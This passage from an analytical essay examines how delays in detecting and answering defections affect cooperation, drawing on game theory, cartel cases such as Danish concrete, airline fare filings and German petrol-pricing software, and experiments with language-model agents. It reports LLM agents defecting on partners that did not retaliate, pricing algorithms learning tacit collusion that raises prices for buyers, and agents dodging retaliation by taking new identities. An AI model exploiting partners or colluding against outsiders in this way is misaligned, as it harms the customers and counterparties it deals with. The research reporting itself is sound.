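Players can prevent this by deliberately waiting to respond, as Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers show in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (2013). In their model, evidence about each period arrives after a random lag, and no player knows when the others have received it. If the lag never exceeds a known limit, the players can split the game into several interleaved games, called threads, and play each one separately.

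For example, suppose the developers act monthly and evidence always arrives within two months. One thread consists of January, April, July and October, another starts in February and a third in March. What a developer does in April depends only on what happened in January and in earlier months of the same thread. Everyone has the evidence about January by April, so each thread works like an ordinary repeated game without delays. This requires the evidence to show which month it refers to.

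Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers prove that patient enough players can still reach any outcome they could sustain without the lags at every sufficiently low discount rate. The players need more patience with the lags, because each thread has three months between rounds instead of one. For the two developers, the highest discount rate at which the trigger strategy works falls from about 11 a year to 3.7. A planned wait therefore weakens deterrence as much as any other delay of the same length, but it lets everyone respond to the same facts.

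Threads can also work when evidence occasionally arrives very late or never. With two players, they work if evidence seldom fails to arrive and what arrives is almost always accurate. In the proof for larger groups with noisier evidence, players can send each other messages every period. A player who has received no evidence must also think it unlikely that the others have received none.

These results describe what very patient players could achieve, not how long real parties should wait. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) likewise finds that patient players can still sustain the usual range of outcomes when delays are fixed but differ between pairs of players. But in one example with less patient players, some equilibria disappear.

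### Severity in place of speed

If B cannot respond sooner, it may be able to punish for longer. Suppose B suspends cooperation for P years after a total delay of L, and then both developers resume it. A gains g a year during the delay and loses π a year during the suspension, so the threat deters A if

g(1 − e^(−rL)) ≤ π·e^(−rL)(1 − e^(−rP)).

Once even a permanent suspension is too weak, B needs an outside penalty, such as a deposit that A forfeits. If A loses an amount F when the agreement ends, deterrence requires

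F ≥ (g·e^(rL) − π − g)/r.

The table applies both conditions to the two developers at r = 1.

| Total delay | Suspension needed | Outside penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 weeks | none |
| 3 months | 2.5 months | none |
| 6 months | 7 months | none |
| 9 months | 16 months | none |
| 10 months | 2 years | none |
| 11 months | permanent | none |
| 1 year | permanent | 0.4 |
| 2 years | permanent | 9.8 |
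| 3 years | permanent | 35 |

For delays of up to about six months, a suspension roughly as long as the delay is enough. Beyond that, each extra month of delay requires a much longer suspension, and at 11 months even a permanent suspension is not enough. Because A can always secure 0 by defecting, B can take away at most the value of future cooperation, which totals 3 at this discount rate, unless there is an outside penalty.

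An outside penalty raises this ceiling, but the penalty needed grows exponentially with the delay. A two-year delay requires a penalty of more than three times what A earns from a year of cooperation, and a three-year delay requires nearly twelve times. A also has to be able to pay the penalty, and somebody has to be able to collect it.

Longer suspensions do more harm when the defection was a mistake. Before discounting, each developer loses about 4 from a 16-month suspension, compared with 0.2 from a three-week one. A party that can respond quickly can punish lightly, which limits the damage when it misjudges.

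Gradual tit for tat, one of the seven strategies in the training programs that Su and colleagues used, answers an opponent's first defection with one round of retaliation, the second with two, and so on. It follows each bout of retaliation with two rounds of cooperation. When the seven strategies and the machine-learned rule all played one another, gradual tit for tat had the highest average payoff, narrowly ahead of the learned rule. It suits a 20-round game, but in a long relationship the tenth mistake would bring ten rounds of retaliation. A long-term agreement would need to stop counting old defections after some time.

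## Evidence from markets where firms watch each other's prices

Cartels provide some of what laboratory experiments lack, since their members are companies that have a lot of money at stake and can hide what they do. A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to keep prices high. High prices raise their joint profit, but each seller could earn more by undercutting the rest. This is a social dilemma in which keeping to the agreed price is cooperation and a secret discount is defection. The cooperation harms buyers, who pay the higher price.

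Sellers can sometimes keep prices high without any agreement because each expects the others to match a price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion.

### Secret discounts

Stigler argues in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) that enforcing a cartel consists mainly of detecting secret discounts. Once the other sellers know about a discount, they can match it, and it is no longer worth giving. A cartel that detects discounts slowly must settle for prices not much above the competitive level, so that its members gain little by cheating.

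A made-up market with two sellers shows why. Neither seller has any costs. Each sells 12 units a year, minus 2 for every euro of its own price, plus 1 for every euro of its rival's price. If each sets its most profitable price given the other's, each charges €4 and earns €32 a year. If they maximise their joint profit, each charges €6 and earns €36. The table counts only profit above €32 and assumes that undercutting ends the cartel for good once the rival responds.

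| Agreed price | Cooperation payoff (π) | Defection gain (g) | Longest delay at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4.50 | 1.75 | 0.28 | 24 months |
| €5 | 3.00 | 1.13 | 16 months |
| €6 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 8 months |

If the sellers raise the price by €1 instead of €2, they lose a quarter of their extra profit, but the gain from undercutting falls by three-quarters. The cartel can then survive twice as long a delay before the other sellers respond to undercutting.

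Stigler also predicted which buyers would suffer most from collusion. If rivals have a 1 percent chance of hearing about any one discount, a seller who gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63 percent chance of being found out, and one who gives them to 1,000 is almost certain to be. Collusion should therefore work better against many small buyers than against a few large ones. It should work best against governments that open sealed bids in public, since this reveals every price at once. It should work badly in construction, where the important buyers keep changing and a lost order reveals little about a rival's price.

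Often the only evidence of a discount is a fall in sales or in the market price, and weak demand can cause either. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that restrict output until the market price drops below an agreed trigger, then compete for a fixed time before restricting output again. In the model's equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows this, but low demand still sets off price wars. The firms have to go through with them, because otherwise any firm could overproduce and blame the low price on demand. These price wars are the costly false alarms described earlier, and they make field evidence harder to interpret, since repeated price wars can be a sign of a working cartel as well as a failed one.

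### Denmark publishes the discounts

In October 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete. Sellers had public list prices but gave confidential discounts averaging 25 to 31 percent. The authority hoped builders would use the information to bargain for lower prices. It collected invoices from 18 plants in three regions and published each plant's average price and the average of its five lowest prices.

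Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for the two grades rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while inflation was 1 to 2 percent. Between April 1994, when the first figures came out, and July, prices at four plants in and around Aarhus, Denmark, rose by 20 to 25 percent. Variation around the mean price fell from up to 30 percent to between 2 and 4 percent, and the largest discounts disappeared.

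Albaek and colleagues think that construction's recovery from a recession at the time explains little of the rise in prices. Concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, production had been over 50 percent higher than in 1994, yet plants had used only about 41 percent of their capacity. Wages and energy prices barely moved in 1994, and cement became cheaper.

The study has no proper control group, because the authority refused to release its earlier data and no comparable figures for other regions were public. Two comparisons partly make up for this. The average price of all grades of concrete did not show the same jump as the prices of the two published grades. Prices rose most in Aarhus, where the plants whose prices were published had nearly the whole market. They rose less in Copenhagen, where the authority sampled only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland,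 where the plants had few close rivals.

Publication made detection more certain, but detection was still slow. The figures covered only the first month of each quarter and appeared about three months later, so a discount that began in February could stay hidden until July. Before 1994, a rival might never have learned of it. The statistics also identified the plant, so rivals knew whom to respond to. Albaek and colleagues point out that a trade association could hardly have provided figures this reliable, because a firm that gives secret discounts also has a reason to misreport its prices. The authority stopped publishing in 1996, noting that the gap between actual and list prices had narrowed only because actual prices rose.

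### The airlines' shared fare system

US airlines could already see each other's fares quickly in the late 1980s. A shared computer system allegedly helped them agree on fares and punish any airline that undercut them. Eight airlines filed their fare changes at least once every working day with the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATPCO), which they owned and which sent the changes to all of them. This account is the US Department of Justice's side of *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994), which the airlines settled without a trial or any admission.

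Airlines could file fares with a future start date. An airline that wanted higher fares could propose an increase weeks ahead, see which competitors filed the same one, and withdraw or postpone its own if the others did not follow. It lost no sales while it waited, so the loss from cooperating alone (s) fell to zero, which removed most of the risk of trying to cooperate.

The system also let airlines label their retaliation. In April 1989, American offered a discount on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta extended it to all its own flights on the route. American matched Delta's discount but set it to expire within days. It also filed the same low fares, with the same footnote code, between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs. A Delta employee called this "obvious retaliation". Delta restricted its discount to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before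 they expired. The Department of Justice estimated the effect at up to $138 on a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago.

Without such labels, Delta might have mistaken the Atlanta fares for a new attack and retaliated in kind, much as two tit-for-tat players keep punishing each other after a mistake. Having thousands of routes also helped the airlines, because American could retaliate on the routes where it would hurt Delta most.

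The US Department of Justice identified more than 50 agreements affecting hundreds of routes. Its expert estimated that one agreement cost travellers at least $11 million on 29 of the 400 routes it covered. According to MLex's *US DOJ reaches antitrust settlement with United, American, Alaska airlines* (1994), the department thought the system had raised the cost of tickets by over $1 billion between 1988 and 1992.

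The settlement banned future start dates, limited the use of expiry dates, and stopped ATPCO from showing fare changes to airlines before travel agents' booking systems received them. In *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, Miller (2010) compared parts of the market that the case was likely to affect with parts where an effect was less likely. Fares fell during the investigation but rose again after the settlement, and Miller concluded that the case had at best a temporary effect on collusion, possibly because airlines could still see and match each other's current fares within a day or so. The signalling devices may have mattered less than the Justice Department believed, or the airlines may have found substitutes.

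### Petrol stations that match price cuts at once

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority, which passes the prices on to apps for motorists. Rival stations can see them too. Around 2017, software that monitors these prices and automatically adjusts a station's own became widely available. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used the software's arrival to study what happens when sellers start responding faster.

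They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, describe the method in a summary with the same title. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of four things changed abruptly within four weeks:

- how often it changed its price
- how fast it responded to rivals
- how it responded to oil prices
- how it responded to the weather

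About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017. A well-run station might buy the software and also earn more for other reasons, so the team based its estimates on how widely each station's brand had adopted it.

Adoption raised margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price, by about 15 percent on average. The effect depended on the competition:

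| Local market | Effect on margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | no significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | no change |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | almost 40 percent higher |

The software did not raise margins at stations without local rivals, as it should have if it worked just by predicting demand better. Where all the stations had adopted it, they became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Clark and Ershov argue that fast matching leaves a station almost no time to profit from undercutting.

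This also suggests why one adopter was not enough. Although a fast station can deter its slow rival, the rival cannot deter it. The two AI developers would have the same problem if, for example, A could respond within a month and B only after 18 months. With r = 1, defecting is worth 0.40 to B and 3.88 to A, compared with 3 from keeping the agreement. A would defect even though the average delay is only 9.5 months, because the slower party also has to respond within the 11-month limit.

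The incentive condition cannot be the whole explanation for petrol stations. At r = 0.1, the two sellers in the made-up market could sustain the full cartel price even with a delay of more than six years, and a station manager who checks prices once a day is far quicker. The software may have helped by making the response certain, or by reducing what a station lost while it waited for a rival to follow a price rise. A draft of the study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), reports that margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software. The team takes this as a sign that the programs had to learn not to undercut each other. The data could not rule out that rivals bought the same software and its supplier in effect coordinated their prices.

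### When only one seller is fast

Prices can also rise without any agreement or threat of punishment when one seller can reprice faster than another. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, modelled a seller that can change its price more often than its rival. The fast seller always charges whatever earns it the most given the rival's current price. The slow seller knows that if it cuts its price, the fast one will soon cut too, so it gains less from a low price and sets a higher one. The fast seller then raises its own price but still undercuts the slow one.

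The table applies this to the made-up market, with a fast seller that responds almost at once. The slow seller's figure comes first. The last column shows how much each seller could gain by changing its price if its rival did not respond.

| Situation | Prices | Profits | Gain if the rival did not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speed, competing | €4, €4 | 32, 32 | 0, 0 |
| Unequal speed, competing | €4.29, €4.07 | 32.1, 33.2 | 0.14, 0 |
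| Cartel | €6, €6 | 36, 36 | 4.50, 4.50 |

In the cartel, both sellers pass up a large immediate gain because they fear what the other would do later. When one seller is faster than the other, the fast seller gives up no immediate gain, because its response to a price cut is its most profitable move at that moment. Neither seller then needs to care about the distant future. Buyers pay more in both cases, but only the cartel is cooperation in a social dilemma. The slow seller earns slightly more than it would at equal speed, so it has no reason to become faster.

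Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large US online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday. When one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fastest changed their prices for the same product more often over the next three days. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 percent more.

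The model predicts this, although slow retailers might also have customers who care less about price. Brown and MacKay found that shipping and distribution costs were not a main cause of the differences. They fitted the model to these retailers and estimated that prices were 5 percent higher on average than if all five had set prices simultaneously. That figure comes from a simulation and depends on the model being right.

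The German results do not fit this explanation, because margins there did not change when only one of two stations adopted a pricing program. Brown and MacKay suggest that the results could instead be explained by collusion, or by both stations' programs committing them in advance to a formula for responding. In the made-up market, a seller whose rival's program copies its prices does best by charging €6, the full cartel price. The program needs no memory of past defections and no plan to punish them. Once both sides can commit to instant matching, it becomes hard to distinguish ordinary competition from the effects of feared retaliation.

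Giving the slow seller faster software could lower prices or raise them. In the version of the model where sellers cannot commit to a formula, it would remove the effect of unequal speed. Among the German petrol stations, however, prices rose when the last slow seller caught up.

### Slowing sellers down

The harm a cartel does to its customers is not part of the condition for sustaining cooperation, so fast detection and response can sustain price-fixing just as they can sustain an agreement that benefits everyone. Regulators have reason to slow responses when cooperation harms outsiders.

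Some governments restrict when petrol stations can change their prices. Stations in Western Australia must announce the next day's price by 2 pm and then keep it for 24 hours. Austria lets stations raise prices only once a day but cut them at any time. Tam (2023) reports in *Price Setting Rules and Competition* that two studies found the Austrian rule increased competition. One of the two also found no significant effect on prices in Western Australia. Both studies had to use other countries for comparison, so Tam tested such rules in the laboratory.

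In markets with three sellers and separate rounds, sellers colluded less when they could change prices four times a round instead of once, because they kept undercutting each other. But in hour-long markets with two sellers, prices were higher when sellers could change them at any moment than when changes took effect only every 20 seconds.

In a third version, price changes took effect every 2.5 seconds, and collusion was virtually the same as with 20-second intervals. If sellers had colluded less in the 20-second version because undercutting stayed profitable for longer, cutting the delay to an eighth should have moved prices towards the unrestricted level. Tam concludes that the regular intervals themselves prompted sellers to start price wars.

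Twenty seconds is about 0.6 percent of an hour, so the gain from undercutting was already small and a shorter delay could not reduce it much. Friedman and Oprea's players, whose steps took up a much larger share of the game, did cooperate more as the steps got shorter. Once responses are fast enough, when decisions are scheduled may matter more than further speed, and a fixed date for reconsidering an agreement could give the parties an occasion to defect.

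## What delay does to cooperation between AI agents

Unlike pricing programs, which do one narrow job, agents built on large language models can do many kinds of tasks, including interacting with agents that other companies run. Each agent may serve its own user, so these interactions can be social dilemmas. Software can respond to a defection much faster than a person can, but messages still take time to arrive.

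### Two language models in a delayed dilemma

*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) adapted Friedman and Oprea's 60-second game for pairs of language-model agents. Some games used GPT-5-mini and others used Claude Sonnet 4. Every second, each agent chose to cooperate or defect. An agent scored 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting on a cooperator.

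Each choice took between 0 and 20 seconds to reach a central server, depending on the setting. The server then changed the payoffs and notified the other agent at the same moment. That agent could see a defection as soon as it changed the payoffs, but its response took the full delay to register. Nearly all of the lag was therefore an effect delay, which makes this close to one of the experiments Friedman and Oprea had suggested.

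Before each choice, an agent received the current state of the game and a history of the last 15 seconds. It then wrote down what it inferred about the other agent and what it expected each action to lead to. The prompt mentioned the delay, but the only goal it gave the agent was to maximise its own reward.

Nishimoto and colleagues ran ten trials at each delay and scored the last 20 seconds of each trial. With both models, mutual cooperation was highest without a delay, fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Exploitation, in which one agent defected while the other cooperated, rose and then fell as the delay increased, while mutual defection hardly changed.

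The agents' written reasoning helps explain the fall in cooperation. In one game with a 5-second delay, an agent wrote, "They didn't retaliate against my defection", took this as a sign of patience, and chose to defect. Nishimoto and colleagues explain the recovery by noting that the agents played something close to tit for tat but soon returned to cooperation after defecting. This led to cycles of exploitation and counter-exploitation at moderate delays, but fewer cycles occurred at long delays because each response took so long.

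They checked this explanation with a simple model. An agent copies the other's action with probability p, and otherwise defects with probability αD, where D is the delay in seconds. With p at 0.8 or 0.9 and α at 0.1 or 0.2, the model largely reproduced the curve.

But the model also suggests that the recovery may be temporary. Suppose that p = 0.9 and α = 0.1, both agents start by cooperating, and they choose again every second. Once the delay reaches 10 seconds, αD reaches 1, so each agent makes an unprovoked defection one time in ten. These defections persist because the agents copy each other, and new ones add to them, but each round of copying takes a full delay. A 60-second game fits about five rounds of copying at a 10-second delay and only two at a 20-second delay. The table shows how often both agents cooperate under these rules.

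| Delay | Last 20 seconds of a 60-second game | After a very long time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 5 seconds | 47% | 25% |
| 10 seconds | 39% | 0% |
| 15 seconds | 56% | 0% |
| 20 seconds | 66% | 0% |

In the model, cooperation looks better at long delays only because the game ends before defection spreads. If the same is true of the language models, the recovery would disappear in a longer game. The 15-second history may also have affected the result. When a response registered after 20 seconds, the defection that provoked it was no longer in the history, so the retaliation could look unprovoked.

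Nishimoto and colleagues ran only ten trials per delay and report averages and standard deviations without significance tests. The fall in cooperation is the more credible finding because it appeared with both models and agrees with the experiments on people.

The agents were also all assigned the same personality, which was as agreeable, neurotic and careless as the scale allowed. This matters because the explanation depends on agents returning quickly to cooperation. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* that small changes in wording can have large effects. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated unless the other player had just exploited it, but it defected almost every time when the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" was added. Nishimoto and colleagues gave their agents a similar goal, so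 the assigned agreeableness may be why those agents cooperated at all.

Delays between real programs are usually much shorter. Nishimoto and colleagues give the example of robots and a self-driving car negotiating a junction, with lags of 1 and 50 milliseconds. Calford and Oprea found that, for people, the effect of a delay depended on its length relative to the whole game. If that holds for software, a 50-millisecond lag would be as harmful as the 5-second delay only in an encounter lasting 0.6 seconds.

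### An alarm that has to cross a network

A company may run copies of an agent in many places. If one copy detects a defection, the others cannot respond until they learn of it. In *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication*, Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) worked out how fast the news must travel. In their example, two vendors' security programs run side by side on a network of servers. On each server, the programs can share threat data, which improves detection for both, or withhold it to save resources.

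In the model, the two vendors' programs play one prisoner's dilemma on each of n servers, one server at a time and in random order. A program has information about which server it is on and what messages it has received, but not about how many servers remain, so it can't wait until the last one to defect. All programs cooperate until one detects a defection. That program sends an alarm to its neighbours, which pass it on, and every program that has received the alarm defects.

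The limit depends on τ, the number of rounds an alarm needs to travel between the two servers that are furthest apart. A defecting vendor can exploit the other on at most τ + 1 servers before the alarm has reached all of them. Write a for the payoff from mutual defection, c for mutual cooperation and b for defecting on a cooperator, with 0 for cooperating with a defector. Mordo and colleagues prove that full cooperation is an equilibrium if

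b ≤ c + (c − a) × (n − τ)(n − τ − 1) / ((2n − τ)(τ + 1)).

To apply this to the two developers' payoffs, we add 1 to each so that the lowest is 0. The payoffs are then 1 for mutual defection, 4 for mutual cooperation and 6 for defecting on a cooperator. With 20 servers, a vendor that always cooperates earns 80. The table shows the average earnings of a vendor that starts defecting at a random point, after an average of 9.5 rounds of cooperation.

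| Slowest path for an alarm | Average rounds of exploiting the other | Average rounds of mutual defection | Defector's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 1.0 | 9.5 | 53.5 |
| 2 rounds | 2.9 | 7.7 | 62.8 |
| 6 rounds | 6.0 | 4.6 | 78.3 |
| 7 rounds | 6.6 | 3.9 | 81.5 |
| 10 rounds | 8.3 | 2.3 | 89.8 |

Cooperation survives if an alarm takes six rounds to travel the slowest path between servers, but it may not if the alarm takes seven. Whether a network stays within this limit can depend on its shape. If each link takes one round, an alarm reaches every server within two rounds when they all connect to a central hub, but can take up to ten when they form a ring.

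Mordo and colleagues apply the slowest path's delay to the whole network, so their condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose one server's link to the hub takes six rounds instead of one. The slowest path then takes seven rounds and the condition fails, even though the other 19 servers can still alert one another within two rounds. A vendor that defected would usually earn less than the formula assumes. Mordo and colleagues suggest studying the network's exact layout next.

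Adding servers helps cooperation if alarms do not slow down in proportion, because a defector then has more to lose. In networks with a few highly connected hubs, the longest alarm delay grows more slowly than the number of servers, so cooperation becomes easier as the network expands.

### Late fines, late payouts and costly checks

In other simulations, players copy whoever earns more instead of working out the best strategy. The effect of a delay in these models depends on what is delayed.

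In *Time-dependent effects hinder cooperation on the public goods game*, Alfaro and Sanjuán (2022) placed players on a grid where each shared a common fund with its neighbours. Some players, called punishers, contributed to the fund and also paid to have defectors fined. When fines were immediate, punishers became the most common type over a range of returns on contributions. When fines arrived five steps late, punishers nearly died out and defectors became more common. Punishers still paid at once, while defectors had time to spread before their fines arrived.

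Szolnoki and Perc (2013), in *Decelerated invasion and waning moon patterns in public goods games*, used a similar grid without fines and delayed the payout from the common fund. Moderate delays helped cooperators survive at lower returns, because defectors could no longer profit quickly and spread. The benefit began to shrink when the delay increased from 11 rounds to 20. At 50 rounds, the fund grew so large that a defector who ended up among long-standing contributors could collect much of what they had built up.

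A defector enjoys its gain for longer if the fine is late, but has to wait for the gain if the payout is late. A marketplace for software agents could therefore hold a seller's payment until the buyer has checked the work. But these simulated players do not look ahead, and Szolnoki and Perc note that their patterns cannot arise in a population where everyone mixes with everyone else. The results are therefore a poor guide to the best length of delay for agents that plan. The effect of delay may not be steady for people either. *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (2020), an experiment on formal sanctions, found that the effect did not consistently rise or fall as the delay grew.

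These models also assume that players can see defections without using time or computing power. Checking another agent's work can take both, and tit for tat requires a check every round. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares tit for tat with a strategy that checks every round until the partner has built up a good record, and only occasionally after that. If a later check reveals a defection, the strategy returns to tit for tat permanently. The paper also includes an exploiter that cooperates until it has earned trust and then always defects.

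The table applies their formulas to a 50-round game in which the payoff is 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and 2 for defecting on a cooperator. Each check reduces the checker's payoff by 0.25, and three rounds of cooperation are enough to earn trust.

| How often a trusting player checks | Payoff when two such players meet | Exploiter's payoff | Average rounds before it is caught |
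|---|---|---|---|
| Every round (tit for tat) | 37.5 | not applicable | not applicable |
| 1 round in 4 | 46.3 | 10.3 | 4 |
| 1 round in 25 | 48.8 | 44.9 | 21 |

Checking one round in four avoids most of the payoff a player would lose by checking every round, and the exploiter still earns far less than an honest partner. With one check in 25 rounds, the exploiter earns almost as much as an honest partner. Similarly, in the simulations, occasional checks raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but reducing them from 25 percent of rounds to 4 percent lowered it. Occasional checking also helped when players sometimes defected by mistake, because a player that was not checking did not retaliate. The benefit in the prisoner's dilemma was largest when 2 to 3 percent of actions were mistakes.

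### Whether AI agents respond to the incentive

A shorter delay can deter an agent only if the agent takes later consequences into account. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested this with six language models from 2024 and 2025, which played four social dilemmas against one another. They told each model to maximise its own points and compared several arrangements that can all, in theory, make cooperation an equilibrium:

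- Under repetition, the same players meet again.
- Under reputation, players change partners every round but see the new partner's recent actions. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners behaved.
- Under mediation, players can let a third party choose for them, and its choice depends on who else has done so.
- Under a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

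The next table gives the average scores, where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | Average score | After selection for high earners |
|---|---|---|
| Single play | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | not tested |
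| Reputation with fuller records | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models clearly responded to the prospect of meeting again, but not to how likely another round was, which Tewolde and colleagues varied from 70 to 90 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. This is weak evidence that the incentive had no effect on them, because every probability tested was high enough to favor cooperation. With the payoffs in that game, cooperation is an equilibrium once another round is at least 50 percent likely, and from 67 percent it is the better choice even if the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

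Pal and colleagues tested a wider range, from a 1 percent to a 50 percent chance that the game would end after each round. As the chance rose, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became less cooperative in some situations, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not change its strategy. After being exploited, it defected once and then cooperated again, so a constant defector would earn 5 and 1 in alternate rounds. At a 50 percent chance of ending, the defector would earn 7.3 points per game on average, compared with 6 for steady cooperation. Only GPT-5 defected in the last round of a game with a known length of ten rounds.

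Claude Sonnet 4 did respond to delay in the games that Nishimoto and colleagues ran. There, an agent could see that nobody had retaliated, whereas Pal and colleagues' models had to work out what a stated probability implied. Language models may respond more readily to consequences they have seen than to ones they must calculate, but the two studies used different prompts and neither tested this directly.

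When partners changed, the average score fell from 0.59 to 0.32, even though the new partners could see an agent's record. More information made the result worse. Under reputation, cooperation was also lower when the chance of further rounds was higher, the opposite of what we would expect from the incentives. The models often expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that they struggled to interpret the histories and had no shared rule for doing so, but cautions that other versions of reputation might work better.

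Mediation and contracts avoid the delay. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator can cooperate on behalf of both players if both use it, and defect on behalf of a player who uses it alone. A defector then gains nothing, even in the first round. A contract can have the same effect. In that game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector give the cooperator 1.5, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. Both mediation and contracts need someone to carry them out, which is a stronger requirement than being able to retaliate. Tewolde also warns that they could help agents collude in ways that harm other people, a risk that pricing algorithms already raise.

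Simpler learning algorithms also respond to incentives, but less readily than people. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared humans with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates how much each action is worth in each situation. The study covered twelve combinations of three payoffs for mutual cooperation and four discount factors, with 1,000 simulations of each. With the standard settings, humans cooperated more than the algorithm in all twelve, and the difference was statistically significant in eight.

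In one of these cases, the next round counted for 0.75 of the current one. This comfortably met the even-odds condition for cooperation, and humans cooperated about 60 percent of the time, but the algorithms cooperated only 0.35 percent of the time. When the next round counted for 0.90, the algorithms' rate rose to about 40 percent. In the model with a fixed delay, responding 2.7 times as fast would raise the discount factor by the same amount. Faster responses could therefore make such algorithms cooperate much more often, although Kasberger and colleagues varied the discount factor, not the delay.

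The algorithms' settings also affected how much they cooperated. Algorithms that tried many more random actions during training cooperated slightly more than humans where cooperation was easiest to sustain, but less than humans in most other cases. With standard settings and a fixed partner, many algorithms learned a strategy of cooperating only after both players had defected, so two algorithms using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. This strategy disappeared when the algorithms trained with changing partners in larger groups, and a version of the trigger strategy became common instead.

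### What a fast response depends on

Retaliation works only if it reaches the party that defected. An agent that can return under a new name escapes it, however quickly others detect the breach. Suppose that a new identity costs K and that others trust newcomers immediately. A defector can then gain g per year for the length of the delay L, change its name and start again. Ignoring discounting, this doesn't pay if

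K ≥ gL.

If agents can get new identities for free, they can defect and return without a record, so no response is fast enough to deter them. When a new identity has a cost, a faster response lowers the cost needed to deter defection. With the developers' payoffs, that cost is 0.17 when the delay is one month and 0.005 when it is one day. It could be a deposit, or a trial period in which others do not yet cooperate with a newcomer, though honest newcomers would bear it too. In CoopEval, the models cooperated more in the first round of the reputation games, when nobody had a record, than they later did with partners who had just cooperated. Agents that behave like this would reward others for discarding their records.

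Others also need a usable record of what the agent did. The record has to go back further than the delay, or an agent may mistake retaliation for a new attack. It also has to reach everywhere the agent's owner does business, as the alarm does in Mordo and colleagues' network. But the weak results for reputation in CoopEval suggest that a long record helps little if agents don't know how to interpret it.

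Finally, the defector must have future dealings to lose. An agent that a company creates for one task and then deletes has none of its own. In Mordo and colleagues' model, the two programs on a server meet only once, but cooperation survives because the same two vendors meet again on other servers. For short-lived agents, the lasting identity may therefore have to belong to the company that runs them, and others must be able to tell which company that is.

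## When a single defection can win outright

In the cases so far, a defector gains a little at a time and stops gaining once the others respond. Other breaches bring almost no benefit until they succeed. A half-finished nuclear weapon is of little use to the state secretly building it, but once the weapon works, other states may never be able to undo the advantage. Breakout time is how long a violator needs, from the start of a breach, to gain such an advantage.

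Suppose developer A could break the agreement and, after 12 months, gain a lasting lead worth W. W already accounts for anything developer B could do afterwards, so a threat to retaliate later adds no deterrence. Only a response that takes effect within the 12 months can stop A, so B's total delay must be shorter than this breakout time. If B needs one month to decide and two to act, as in the earlier timeline, it has nine months to detect the defection.

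B will rarely be certain of responding in time. Let p be the chance that it does, and K what A then loses compared with keeping the agreement. Breaking the agreement does not pay if

(1 − p)W ≤ pK, or p ≥ W/(W + K).

At r = 1 the agreement is worth 3 to A, so K is about 3 if B's response ends the agreement. If the lead is worth 30, then to deter A, B must be at least 91 percent likely to stop it. An outside penalty of 27 would raise K to 30 and lower the required chance of stopping A to 50 percent. Patience no longer helps much, because a patient developer values both the lasting lead and the agreement more.

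The next table shows how the average total delay affects A's choice when the breakout time is 12 months and the delay follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one month.

| Average total delay | Chance that B stops A in time | A's average gain from the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 0.1% | 30.0 |
| 14 months | 2% | 29.2 |
| 13 months | 16% | 24.8 |
| 12 months | 50% | 13.5 |
| 11 months | 84% | 2.2 |
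| 10 months | 98% | −2.2 |
| 9 months | 99.9% | −3.0 |
| 6 months | almost 100% | −3.0 |

Cutting the average delay from 11 months to 10 turns a profitable breach into a losing one. Cutting it from 15 to 14 or from 9 to 6 hardly changes A's prospects. But when gains are gradual, every month B cuts from the delay reduces A's profit.

Responding reliably on time also matters more when a single defection can win outright. A random delay deterred gradual cheating better than a fixed delay with the same average, but here variation makes deterrence harder for a party that would usually respond in time. B can deter A with an average delay of up to 10.7 months if the standard deviation is one month, but only up to 8 months if it is three.

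### Detection early enough to respond

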